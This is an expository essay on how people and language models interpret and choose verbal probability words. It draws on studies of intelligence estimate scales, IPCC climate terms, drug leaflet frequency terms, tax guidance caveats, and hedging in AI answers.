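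Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, pooled 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 and calculated averages for 35 expressions. The table shows four of these averages, the health figures for "rare" and "very likely", and typical figures for "possible" and "likely".

| Expression | Average reading | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 7% | 0–14% (confidence interval) |
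| Rare | 10% | 7–21% (averages of different studies) |
| Possible | About 37% | Clusters near 0% and 50% (individual readers) |
| Perhaps | 50% | 43–57% (confidence interval) |
| Reasonably possible | 62% | 58–66% (confidence interval) |
| Likely | About 70% | 50–95% (individual readers) |
| Very likely | 84% | Not given |
| Definite | 95% | 90–99% (confidence interval) |

The confidence intervals show how precisely the pooled studies estimate an average, but individual readers differ much more widely. The range for "likely" comes from an experiment in Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz's *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, where some people put the word at 50 percent and others at 95.

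Vogel and colleagues conclude that the 35 probability expressions form a common vocabulary, spread evenly from 7 to 95 percent. That may be true of the averages, but for 29 of the expressions the studies disagreed by more than chance would explain. Only one of the 21 samples consisted of patients, and about half were students. Even if the averages are accurate, a patient may take an expression to mean 55 percent when the doctor means 90.

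Some AI researchers already use these averages. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) drew on Vogel and colleagues' work to assign "possible" to estimates between 40 and 55 percent and "likely" to those between 55 and 70. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 70 percent would read nearly every answer in the "likely" band as more certain than it is.

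### A word as a curve

Each word covers a range of probabilities, which a single percentage can't capture. To measure this range, Thomas Wallsten, David Budescu and colleagues in 1986 showed people pairs of spinners with colored sectors of different sizes. For each pair, people judged which spinner a word described better, and by how much. The researchers used many such comparisons to draw a curve for each person and word. The height of the curve, $\mu_w(p)$, runs from 0, where the word $w$ doesn't fit the probability $p$ at all, to 1, where it fits perfectly.

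Suppose one reader's curve for "likely" is a triangle that rises from 0 at 50 percent to 1 at 80 percent, and falls back to 0 at 90 percent. The best-fitting probability is 80 percent. But if the reader averages all the probabilities the word could describe, weighting each by how well it fits, the result is

$$\bar{p} = \frac{\int p\,\mu_w(p)\,dp}{\int \mu_w(p)\,dp} = \frac{0.5 + 0.8 + 0.9}{3} \approx 0.73$$

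or 73 percent. The same person could honestly give either number when asked what "likely" means, so some of the disagreement in surveys may come from the way people answer the question.

Drawing these curves takes many answers from each person. Reagan and colleagues used simpler questions, asking which percentages would be acceptable for each word and which words would be acceptable for each multiple of 5 from 5 to 95 percent. The results were highly consistent with those they got by asking for a single best number.

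Neighboring probability words overlap in meaning. A doctor who thinks a treatment has a 55 percent chance of working could reasonably call success either "possible" or "likely", and might choose between them for reasons other than probability, such as kindness. Patients know this and may try to adjust for it when they interpret the doctor's words.

### What changes a reading

People read a word as a higher probability when the event is common. Wallsten, Samuel Fillenbaum and James Cox showed this in 1986 by attaching the same words to events with high and low base rates (how often such events usually happen). For example, people would read "snow is likely" as a higher percentage in December than in October. Readers can reasonably use what they know about the weather, but they count the month twice if the forecaster already considered it when choosing the word.

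The severity of an event also affects how people interpret probability words. This effect is hard to test because severe events are often rare, and their lower base rate can hide it. Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011) varied how harmful an environmental event would be while trying to keep its likelihood the same. People gave higher percentages for the same word when the consequences were worse.

Politeness is one explanation for why people interpret the same probability word differently. Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert (2006) asked people to imagine a doctor telling them that they would "possibly" develop a condition. People read "possibly" as a higher probability when the condition was deafness than when it was insomnia, and they were more inclined to think the doctor was softening bad news. This suspicion is sometimes correct. Andreadis and colleagues cite a study in which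 polite speakers described risks as lower than less polite speakers did. But a patient who corrects for tact when the doctor was just unsure will end up too pessimistic. Publishing definitions wouldn't fix this by itself, because the patient would also have to believe that the doctor was following them.

Positive and negative phrases can lead to different decisions even when they describe about the same probability. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun (1999) asked people whether a friend with migraines should try a long and expensive treatment. When doctors said there was "some possibility" that it would help, about nine in ten recommended it. When doctors said it was "quite uncertain" that it would help, only about a third did. People told that the chance was 30 to 35 percent fell in between. Positive phrases such as "some possibility" and "some chance" draw attention to the treatment working,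 while negative ones such as "quite uncertain" and "doubtful" draw attention to it failing.

Petridis and colleagues also describe research in which people translated negative expressions into numbers less precisely than positive ones. The tax scale mostly avoids this problem because nearly all its levels describe the chance of success, and tax lawyers do not give "doubtful" opinions.

People are more consistent with themselves than with each other in how they read probability phrases. In 1985, Budescu and Wallsten tested 32 people at a university on the same phrases more than once and found that each person's readings were fairly stable but differed from other people's. Van der Bles and colleagues report the same pattern from several reviews, although they note that some researchers dispute how consistent individuals are once the context changes. This stability may help explain why writers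 don't notice the disagreement. A doctor who used "likely" to mean 75 percent in an old letter will probably read it the same way now, and most people don't realize how much others' readings vary.

Doctors often use words because they expect patients to struggle with numbers. In one survey cited by Andreadis and colleagues, only about 35 percent of obstetrician-gynecologists said they routinely used numbers to discuss screening tests. But patients seem to want numbers. Researchers asked 12 samples of people which they preferred, and in 10 of them most people chose numbers, either alone or with words, though this doesn't prove that they would understand the numbers.

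### Caveats in tax guidance

Readers can also miss uncertainty when a writer expresses it through caveats and exceptions. Cauble (2026) surveyed American adults in October 2023 for *Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance* and analyzed 2,191 responses. Participants read about a taxpayer and then saw an excerpt from an IRS publication, the questions and answer from the IRS website's Interactive Tax Assistant, or an invented phone call. The Interactive Tax Assistant is an automated click-through questionnaire, not a chatbot.

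| Alice's question | Likely legal answer | Wrong or possibly wrong after the publication | Wrong or possibly wrong after the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a raffle prize taxable if she has it sent to a friend? | Yes | 43% | 29% |
| Can she deduct artificial teeth that she got to look better as a model? | No | 47% | 91% |
| Can she deduct whitening for teeth discolored by chemotherapy? | Possibly | 78% | 95% |
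| Can she deduct a trip to escape polluted air, taken on her doctor's advice? | Possibly | 77% | 53% |

The tool made readers more accurate on the first question and much less accurate on the second. Both the publication and the tool include the rule that a prize isn't taxable if the winner refuses it. This exception doesn't apply to Alice, who accepted the prize and gave it away, but it misled some readers. Fewer people relied on it when using the tool, where it appears only after the statement that the prize is taxable. The exception that matters for the artificial teeth is that cosmetic surgery generally isn't deductible. The publication gives this rule elsewhere, but the tool states only that artificial teeth are deductible. Removing caveats helps the readers they don't apply to and harms the others, and the same trade-off applies when a chatbot shortens its answers.

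Although the publication included a warning about cosmetic surgery, nearly half of its readers still got the question about artificial teeth wrong. Many had noticed the warning but decided that the specific section on artificial teeth overrode it. One explained that "there was a section JUST for artificial teeth".

According to the publication, a trip for general health doesn't qualify "even if the trip is made on the advice of a doctor". The tool turns this caveat into a question about whether the trip is for general health and repeats the phrase about the doctor. Some people seem to have thought that a doctor's advice was a requirement they had met. Fourteen people answered yes, learned from the tool that Alice couldn't deduct the trip, and still said that she could.

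The legal answers to the last two questions are uncertain, but the IRS states its rule on whitening without qualification. Readers who concluded that Alice couldn't deduct whitening had understood the guidance correctly, but the guidance itself was at fault because it sounded more certain than the law is.

Readers' confidence didn't help them spot their mistakes. Across groups, 53 to 75 percent of people who were wrong or possibly wrong were very or extremely confident in their interpretation, compared with 53 to 76 percent of people who were probably right. The tool's many questions didn't make people more confident in its answers, although Cauble had expected that they might. Education made no significant difference to the error rates. In the two cases where Alice could owe extra tax, 41 and 48 percent thought relying on the guidance would protect her from penalties, although the protection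 is limited.

### Hedged answers from AI

An AI's hedge can change the probability that readers assign to an answer, how much they trust the system and how good their decisions are. *U-Lens* (2026), a paper on helping people handle uncertainty in long AI answers, cites research on all three effects. A reader can understand a hedge correctly and still make a worse decision because of it, if it lowers their trust in the system and they ignore a correct answer.

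Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers and explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. According to Petridis and colleagues' summary of the results, people systematically overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues also tested explanations that expressed three levels of confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to its real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

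This is encouraging for a fixed scale, because three plain phrases helped people even without published definitions. But the improvement depended on the model's estimates being informative. The experiment also measured what people believed about the answers, not how they would act on them.

Trust in advice depends on who gives it and whether it is welcome. In Swider's experiment, *CPAs vs. AI Tax Advisors*, 302 Americans read about Alex, a web developer who buys lunch at a café during video calls with clients and wonders whether it is deductible. In four of the five groups, either a certified public accountant (CPA) or an AI chatbot told Alex that the question was "a gray area" and then said that the meals were deductible or that they weren't. Participants rated how likely Alex was to rely on the advice, from 0 to 10.

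| Adviser | "Deductible" | "Not deductible" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPA | 8.86 | 6.20 | 7.52 |
| AI chatbot | 7.77 | 6.05 | 6.94 |

People expected Alex to rely slightly more on the accountant, by 0.58 points. They saw the accountant as more expert and more committed to lowering Alex's taxes, and these perceptions explained the difference. They also thought the accountant cared more about Alex, but this had no detectable effect on reliance.

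Whether the advice would save money made a much larger difference, 2.17 points. Tax advisers can read the evidence generously when a client wants a particular answer, and people seem to expect clients to do something similar with advice. A hedge may therefore have less effect on someone who likes the answer. Swider's experiment can't show this directly, because every adviser used the same hedge. Participants were also predicting what a fictional person would do.

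Chatbot advice still influenced the predictions. Swider asked participants whether Alex would claim the deduction and how sure they were, then combined the two answers into a score from −10 (certainly not) to 10 (certainly). Scores averaged 3.97 in a group that saw no advice, 6.63 when the chatbot favored the deduction, and −1.80 when it opposed it.

The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. Neil Rathi, Dan Jurafsky and Kaitlyn Zhou (2025) compared five languages in *Humans Overrely on Overconfident Language Models, Across Languages*. Models expressed uncertainty most often in Japanese, but Japanese readers were more likely than English readers to rely on a hedged answer. Translating a confidence scale word for word could therefore give readers in different countries different impressions of the same answer.

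### Whether hedges improve decisions

Making people rely less on AI is useful only if they reject the wrong answers more often than the right ones. For example, if an AI gets half of its answers wrong, and a reader who rejects an answer finds the right one 40 percent of the time, rejecting answers at random makes the reader less accurate.

| Hedging | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | Reader's final accuracy |
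|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| The same hedge on every answer | 75% | 75% | 47.5% |
| Hedges mostly on wrong answers | 95% | 55% | 57.5% |

In both hedged cases, the reader rejects a quarter of the AI's answers, so measuring only reliance would not distinguish the two cases. But the hedges in one case make the reader less accurate than no hedges would.

In an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often, and got more questions right. The improvement seemed to come from accepting fewer wrong answers, although people still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

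"I'm not sure" and "It's not clear" could express the same confidence level, yet only one clearly changed what people did. Wording also matters with human speakers. In a 2022 experiment, Løhre and Teigen found that people trusted a manager who said "it is very uncertain" more than one who said "I am very uncertain". Anyone designing a confidence scale may therefore need to standardize the whole sentence, not just the probability word.

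The position of the hedge may matter too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw uncertainty marked on individual words, on steps in the reasoning or on the whole answer, while a comparison group saw no marks. Each person answered eight questions with help from an AI that was wrong on four of them, and they could check its answers by following links or searching the web. This even split lets researchers see whether the marks lead people to check the wrong answers or just make them suspicious of every answer.

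Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of advice for AI product designers, recommends first-person hedges, including numerical ones such as "I am 60% confident that", as a possible way to reduce overreliance. It also warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them on their own users.

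## Published scales in intelligence, climate science and medicine

Readers disagree about what "likely" means, so some institutions try to settle the question for their own documents by publishing a definition. American intelligence agencies have done this, and so has the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The European Commission has done it for drug leaflets. Experiments suggest that a separate table of definitions helps only a little, because many readers never open it. Readers follow a scale much better when the numbers appear beside the word.

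### Kent's five levels

In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the questioner, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

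*Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent's 1964 essay for intelligence officers, describes the scale he devised with a colleague, Max Foster. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but the steps were finer than the evidence could support, so they started again from the numbers and kept only five levels. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned modifiers such as "serious" and "distinct". A reader who saw "possible" on its own would then know that the analysts lacked evidence, and wouldn't mistake it for a low probability.

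Kent called colleagues who opposed his scale "poets". One of them thought the scale gave language a bogus precision. The poets also argued that many readers were poets too, and would miss a word's exact meaning however carefully the writer chose it. Kent agreed, and deplored the fact. Other colleagues laughed at the chart.

Enforcement was hopeless, because nobody was going to tell the director of the CIA that a phrase he had just written into an estimate was off the list. Synonyms accumulated, and "we believe" came to mean "probable". Taken literally, "we believe it is likely" would then combine two 75 percent chances:

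$$0.75 \times 0.75 \approx 0.56$$

Kent thought this multiplication ridiculous and wanted only "likely" to count. A chatbot that writes "I think it's probably" raises the same question.

When the CIA republished the essay, its editors noted that Kent's efforts "did not prevail". He had more success with the military. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reports that under Daniel Graham, a general who had once worked for Kent, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) printed Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates.

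### Four scales side by side

The current American scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies. Analysts who state a likelihood must use one of two matching sets of seven terms. One set uses "likely" and the other "probable", and the directive strongly discourages mixing them.

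The table arranges the levels roughly by probability. Kent gave each level as a central figure with a margin, such as 75 percent "give or take about 12", which the table shows as a range.

| Kent, 1964 | Directive 203 | IPCC | European drug leaflets |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Almost certain, 95–99% | Virtually certain, over 99% | – |
| Almost certain, 87–99% | Very likely, 80–95% | Very likely, over 90% | – |
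| Probable, 63–87% | Likely, 55–80% | Likely, over 66% | – |
| Chances about even, 40–60% | Roughly even chance, 45–55% | About as likely as not, 33–66% | – |
| Probably not, 20–40% | Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, under 33% | Very common, over 10% |
| Almost certainly not, 2–12% | Very unlikely, 5–20% | Very unlikely, under 10% | Common, 1–10% |
| – | Almost no chance, 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely, under 1% | Uncommon, 0.1–1% |
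| – | – | – | Rare, 0.01–0.1% |
| – | – | – | Very rare, under 0.01% |

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists call a 7 percent chance "very unlikely", but in medicine a side effect with the same chance is "common". A 60 percent chance is "likely" under Directive 203 but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale. Anyone who reads documents from more than one institution has to remember which scale each one uses. A chatbot that answers questions about wars, weather and medicines would have to choose one scale or switch between them.

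The IPCC's levels also overlap. Anything "very likely" is also "likely", because "likely" means 66 to 100 percent. Tax opinions have a similar ambiguity, since a level can be a minimum or a range. This affects how a record is scored. If 98 of 100 "likely" findings proved true, the IPCC would have met its definition, while analysts using Directive 203 would have been badly underconfident.

### Likelihood and the evidence behind it

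American analysts rate the strength of their evidence separately, as "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence. The agencies call these ratings "confidence levels", although they don't measure probability. In the explanation Marchio reproduces from national estimates, high confidence generally means that the information is good or that the question permits a solid judgment, and low confidence means that the information is doubtful or fragmentary.

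ODNI forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence rating in the same sentence. A reader might take "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" to mean that an attack is very unlikely. Omitting the likelihood also causes trouble. Wheaton's *Looking at the Fine Print* discusses an estimate on Iran that gives only a confidence rating, so the reader has to guess the odds.

The rule didn't end the confusion. Researchers at the National Intelligence University wrote that, as of April 2019, agencies agreed on the three ratings but not on how to choose between them. Some considered only the quality of the sources, while others also considered the number of assumptions or the difficulty of the question. Most reports seemed to use "moderate" by default, so readers learned little from the rating. One analyst complained that the agencies were trying to communicate "on one scale concepts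 that require at least two scales".

Part of the problem is that the two judgments are related. The same paper calls it nonsensical to say that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade Freedonia tomorrow and then express low confidence in that judgment. That seems right for a dramatic event, because only strong evidence could justify such an extreme forecast. But an analyst with almost no information about Sylvania could say that it almost certainly will *not* invade tomorrow, because countries rarely invade each other. Whether that forecast deserves low confidence depends on whether the general record counts as evidence, and the agencies hadn't agreed on that.

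The IPCC has a similar pair of scales. Its authors rate confidence in five steps from "very low" to "very high", based on the evidence and how well it agrees, and use likelihood terms to express probabilities.

Only the likelihoods can be scored directly against events. If an attack doesn't happen, that reveals little about whether "moderate confidence" was the right rating. Checking the confidence ratings would require other evidence, such as whether analysts later revised their low-confidence estimates more than their high-confidence ones.

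### Testing the climate scale

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the intended probability and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the words. Another saw the IPCC's table first and could reopen it at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each word.

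Even with the table, few readers interpreted the terms as the IPCC defines them. The researchers counted a reader's range as consistent only if both ends fell inside the official one. For "very likely", 3 percent of readers without the table and 6 percent with it met that test. Across the four main terms, the figures were 6 and 13.5 percent. The test is strict, since someone who took "very likely" to mean 88 to 97 percent would fail it. But about half of the readers in each group gave a range for "very unlikely" that was entirely above the official maximum of 10 percent.

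The wording of the sentences may have made this worse. The researchers rewrote some sentences to balance the terms, and three of the six with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative. In one, it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". The double negatives can't explain the results for "very likely", though, because that term appeared in ordinary sentences.

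In a much larger follow-up, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues had people in 24 countries read eight IPCC sentences, across 17 languages, and almost 11,000 gave valid responses. Half of the design used the IPCC's existing method, with a table of the terms' ranges available separately, and the other half put the range beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Budescu reports in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016) that putting the range beside the term brought interpretations closer to the IPCC's definitions, helped people tell the terms apart and made interpretations more consistent across languages.

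In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) found that people's interpretations were consistent with the IPCC's definitions 27 percent of the time when the definitions were in a separate table and 40 percent when the range was in the sentence. People opened the table only about one time in eight. In an earlier study by the same team, the average best estimates were 44 percent for "unlikely" and 54 percent for "likely", only 10 points apart, although the IPCC places the two terms on opposite sides of the scale.

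### Testing the intelligence scale

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Directive 203. They gave 924 people, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what the authors meant by "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". They scored each answer by how much it overlapped with the official range. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent, and the official range is 5 to 20, then the two ranges share 10 points out of the 19 they cover together:

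$$\frac{15-5}{20-1} \approx 53\%$$

| What readers saw | Average overlap | Best estimate inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 32% | 59% |
| A link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| A pop-up when the cursor was over the word | 40% | 65% |
| The range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people with the link clicked it, and those who did opened the table for about two of the eight sentences. Among people who used the pop-up, overlap rose to 49 percent, still well below the result for brackets.

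A person who reads "likely (55–80%)" and has to say what "likely" means can copy the range in brackets. The experiment therefore shows only that people notice numbers in front of them, not that they learn the scale. Someone who saw the brackets in one report might interpret "likely" without them in the next report just as before. About one in five best estimates still fell outside the range printed in the same sentence.

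Without help, readers gave best estimates that fell inside the Directive 203 ranges 59 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the IPCC ranges in the earlier study. The scales' different definitions probably explain much of the gap. People in health studies read "very likely" as 84 percent on average, which fits Directive 203's range for the term but is too low for the IPCC's "over 90%".

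### "Common" and "rare" side effects

The European drug terms are the furthest from everyday usage. Andreadis and colleagues compared the official ranges with average readings from their review of health studies:

| Term | Official range | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | Over 10% | 60% |
| Common | 1–10% | 59% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 18% |
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10% |

For "rare", the average estimate is at least 100 times too high. But averages can exaggerate this kind of error. If nine readers in ten took "rare" to mean 0.05 percent and the tenth took it to mean 80 percent, the average would still be about 8 percent. Counting how many readers were wrong avoids this problem. In two studies with 1,053 participants in total, an average of 70 percent gave a figure outside the official range, and errors were more frequent for rarer events.

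The direction of the error also matters. IPCC readers interpret strong statements as closer to 50 percent than intended, so they may underestimate how sure scientists are. Patients who read "common" as 59 percent may refuse a helpful drug because of a side effect that affects at most one user in ten.

### Fitting the definitions to the readers

If people won't learn the official meanings, an institution could adopt the meanings people already use. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) developed methods for doing this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. They collected the numbers people attach to each term and set the boundary between two neighboring terms where readers are equally likely to choose either one. Ranges built from American answers matched about 40 percent of Australian and British readings of the IPCC sentences, compared with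 26 percent for the official ranges. Printing the IPCC's own numbers in the text produces about the same gain.

The drawback of a scale based on people's answers is that it has few words left for a chance of 99 percent or 1 in 10,000, because people read even strong terms as fairly moderate. Wintle and colleagues suggest that some words may have to be reserved for the extremes, whatever people ordinarily mean by them. A drug regulator could hardly avoid doing this, since no everyday word seems to suggest 0.05 percent.

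Budescu recommended that the IPCC redraw the boundaries of its terms to fit ordinary usage, remove the overlaps and print a numerical range every time it uses a term. Authors with better evidence could keep the same term and narrow its range, for example by writing "likely (65–75%)" when the default is 60–85%.

IPCC authors disagreed about whether to change anything. One told Verma, Howgego and Padma that the panel should consider the 2014 study carefully. Another, N. H. Ravindranath, replied that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had "raised any serious objection". But a lack of objections doesn't show that readers understood the terms, because people who misread "likely" generally don't know that they have. The readers in these experiments had no objections either, and Kent's board had approved "serious possibility" without objection.

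### Words against numbers

If readers rely mainly on the number in brackets, the word may be unnecessary. Mandeep Dhami and David Mandel argued in 2021 that intelligence agencies should use numerical probabilities. They accept that numbers are harder to get from analysts and that some readers struggle with them, but they argue that training and practice can reduce these problems, whereas words are inherently vague.

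Levels also discard information. Suppose an analyst's estimates in the "likely" range are accurate and spread evenly from 55 to 80 percent, but the reader sees only the word and assumes the midpoint. For a level of width $w$, this adds an average of $w^2/12$ to the Brier score. Here that is

$$\frac{0.25^2}{12} \approx 0.005$$

which is small beside the 0.0625 that the blanket "70 percent" label cost. The loss matters more for rare disasters. "Almost no chance" covers both 1 percent and 5 percent. If the event would cost \$100 million, the expected loss is \$1 million in one case and \$5 million in the other, and a reader deciding whether to buy protection needs to know which.

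This argument depends on forecasters being able to tell 60 percent from 70 percent. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested that in 2018 with 888,328 forecasts about world politics. They rounded the forecasts to coarser levels, including those that American analysts use, and found that accuracy consistently fell. Rounding would not have reduced accuracy if the finer distinctions had been noise.

Their result counts against a former analyst's proposal, in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, to cut the American scale from seven levels to four. The analyst's practical complaint is stronger. Only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments this analyst wrote or edited used the Directive 203 framework, although analysts often wrote "likely" and "unlikely". Both words are on the official scale, so a reader can't tell whether a particular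 "likely" means 55 to 80 percent or is just ordinary English.

The usual objection to numbers is false precision. A reader may think that "70 percent" came from a calculation when it was an analyst's hunch. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* also points out that people's intuitive percentages tend to be overconfident. But putting the same hunch into words doesn't correct the overconfidence, and a scale with sharp boundaries is falsely precise too. Under Directive 203, moving from 54 to 56 percent changes "roughly even chance" to "likely". A range such as "60 to 80 percent" shows the imprecision more openly than a single number or a word.

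Readers' preferences for numbers are mixed. In January 1976, the DIA began an experiment in which analysts added percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters from A to C for confidence in the sources. Marchio reports that the agency then surveyed 750 readers. Of the 128 who replied, a majority liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. Readers who liked the percentages may have been more likely to reply. The agency dropped the letters and kept the percentages for at least another year. An April 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence found little interest in numerical scales, and the practice faded after its main supporters left. In medicine, most patients say they prefer to have numbers.

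Combining words and numbers seems a sensible compromise, though the order can matter. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments in which "unlikely (20% chance)" led people to think of outcomes at or beyond the end of the possible range, much as "unlikely" did alone. This tendency disappeared with "20% chance (unlikely)". People seem to give the most weight to whatever comes first, so a chatbot would do better to start with the number.

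### Scoring Canadian forecasts

Numbers also make it possible to check a forecaster's record. From 2004 to 2011, for example, Alan Barnes had analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit add a number out of ten to their probability words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues recount that the analysts resisted at first, partly because percentages might look like the product of a scientific measurement. They got used to the numbers, and Barnes reported that using them made people pay more attention to the judgments.

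In 2014, Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 of the forecasts against what had happened. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would occur from events that wouldn't, and their probabilities were well calibrated. Senior analysts made this distinction better than junior ones. The main fault was that analysts expressed more doubt than their record justified, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy. Mandel and Barnes could correct much of this underconfidence afterward by adjusting the stated probabilities.

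Nobody has a comparable record for tax opinions. Events usually show whether a forecast about a war or an election was right, but most tax positions are tested only if someone challenges them. The Canadian study is good evidence that fixed levels with numbers allow an audit. It is much weaker evidence that they improve accuracy, because it had no comparison group working without numbers, and the analysts may have been just as accurate before 2004. Barnes had also run the unit whose work he was scoring, so the check was not fully independent.

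An agency can express its confidence in numbers without checking their accuracy. Don Mathis, an analyst who worked on the DIA's reports in the 1970s, told Marchio that percentages "did not always work well", partly because the agency did not consistently track how accurate its judgments were.

### Trained readers and the public

A defender of the tax scale could dismiss most of these experiments because the participants were students, patients and members of the public, many of them seeing an official scale for the first time. Tax lawyers use the same few phrases throughout their careers and can ask each other what they mean. On this view, a published scale works for trained people who use it repeatedly but would fail for someone asking a chatbot about tea.

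Wintle and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this, since people who were better with numbers followed the scale more closely. The correlation was modest, at 0.25. But training alone doesn't seem to be enough. The same paper cites research in which weather forecasters, whose training links particular phrases to particular numbers, still varied as much as other people when the context changed. Ho and colleagues found that intelligence analysts' own understanding of the terms didn't match their organizations' definitions. Likelihoods and confidence ratings in the same sentence have confused senior officials who regularly read intelligence reports. In the *Williams* merger case, experienced tax specialists disagreed about whether one exchange deserved a "should".

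Tax lawyers may also have an easier task than the readers in these experiments. A client's accountant who sees "substantial authority" doesn't have to turn it into a percentage, because the phrase determines whether the client can skip the disclosure form without risking a penalty. The phrase therefore works partly as an instruction, whereas a patient who reads that a side effect is "common" has to guess the probability and decide what to do from that guess.

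The objection is therefore strongest against a scale that a chatbot company publishes and expects users to look up. If half of the volunteers in an experiment about probability words won't click a link to the definitions, few chatbot users will. The objection is weaker against a chatbot that prints the range in every answer, which costs the company almost nothing and means readers don't have to remember the scale. Most people in the experiments could use a number when they saw one, but none of the experiments measured whether it improved their decisions.

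## How language models understand and choose probability words

A chatbot that labels an answer "likely (55–80%)" helps its reader only if answers with that label are right 55 to 80 percent of the time. The model therefore has to make a usable estimate of its chance of being right and choose words that match the estimate, and it can be good at one of these and bad at the other.

### Estimating internal confidence

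Token probabilities are the most direct measure of internal confidence. Before writing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can take the scores $\ell_A$ to $\ell_D$ for the four answer letters and convert them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{e^{\ell_A}+e^{\ell_B}+e^{\ell_C}+e^{\ell_D}}$$

The highest of the four is the model's confidence in its answer.

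This works less well when the model writes an answer in its own words. Suppose a model is 90 percent sure that a politician was born in 1961, but divides that between "1961" (50 percent), "in 1961" (30 percent) and "August 1961" (10 percent). Whichever version it writes will have a probability of 50 percent or less, although all three give the same year. Averaging the probabilities of the words in an answer can instead overstate the model's confidence. If a model writes "The capital is Canberra" and the four words have probabilities of 99, 99, 99 and 40 percent, the average is 84 percent, even though the model was unsure of "Canberra". Terranova and colleagues note that users of the leading commercial models often can't see token probabilities.

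Anyone can measure agreement among repeated answers. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, asked each question 20 more times and had a second model look for contradictions. Terranova and colleagues took ten answers and used the share that gave the most common one. A small number of repeats gives only a rough estimate. If a model would choose the same answer 70 percent of the time in the long run, the standard error from ten tries is

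$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{10}} \approx 0.14$$

or 14 percentage points, which is more than half the width of the American intelligence agencies' "likely". The result also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At a temperature of zero the answers would nearly always match, however unsure the model was. And at any temperature, repetition misses a mistake that the model makes every time.

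A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to predict, from a model's internal states, whether the model's answer is right. Training one requires access to those states and a set of questions with known answers. The probe may not work on other kinds of questions. A successful probe shows that the internal states contain information about accuracy, but it doesn't show that this information affects the model's choice of words.

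A model asked how confident it is, from 0 to 100, produces "90%" by predicting text, just as it produces "probably", so the number needs checking against internal confidence as much as the word does. In research that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite, models asked about their own explanations gave an average confidence of 94 percent, regardless of how good the explanations were. Terranova and colleagues found that models favored multiples of five. Models also sometimes expressed less than 25 percent confidence in their chosen answer to a four-option question, although a random guess would be right 25 percent of the time.

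### Do models read the words as people do?

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models what number from 0 to 100 each of 11 probability expressions meant, and repeated each question ten times. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and almost exactly matched people's averages for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

Models and people differed most on "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people put at 37. A model that writes "possible" may therefore seriously mislead the readers who put the word near zero.

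Apart from the three fixed points, the models generally gave higher numbers than people. If a model uses "unlikely" for a 20 percent chance of a side effect and the patient takes the word to mean 15 percent, the patient will be too reassured, even if 20 percent was right. The gap between models and people seemed slightly larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", by an average of 2.1 points, but the evidence for that difference was weak.

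The models were more coherent than people in that their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, much closer to 100 than the human total of 85.

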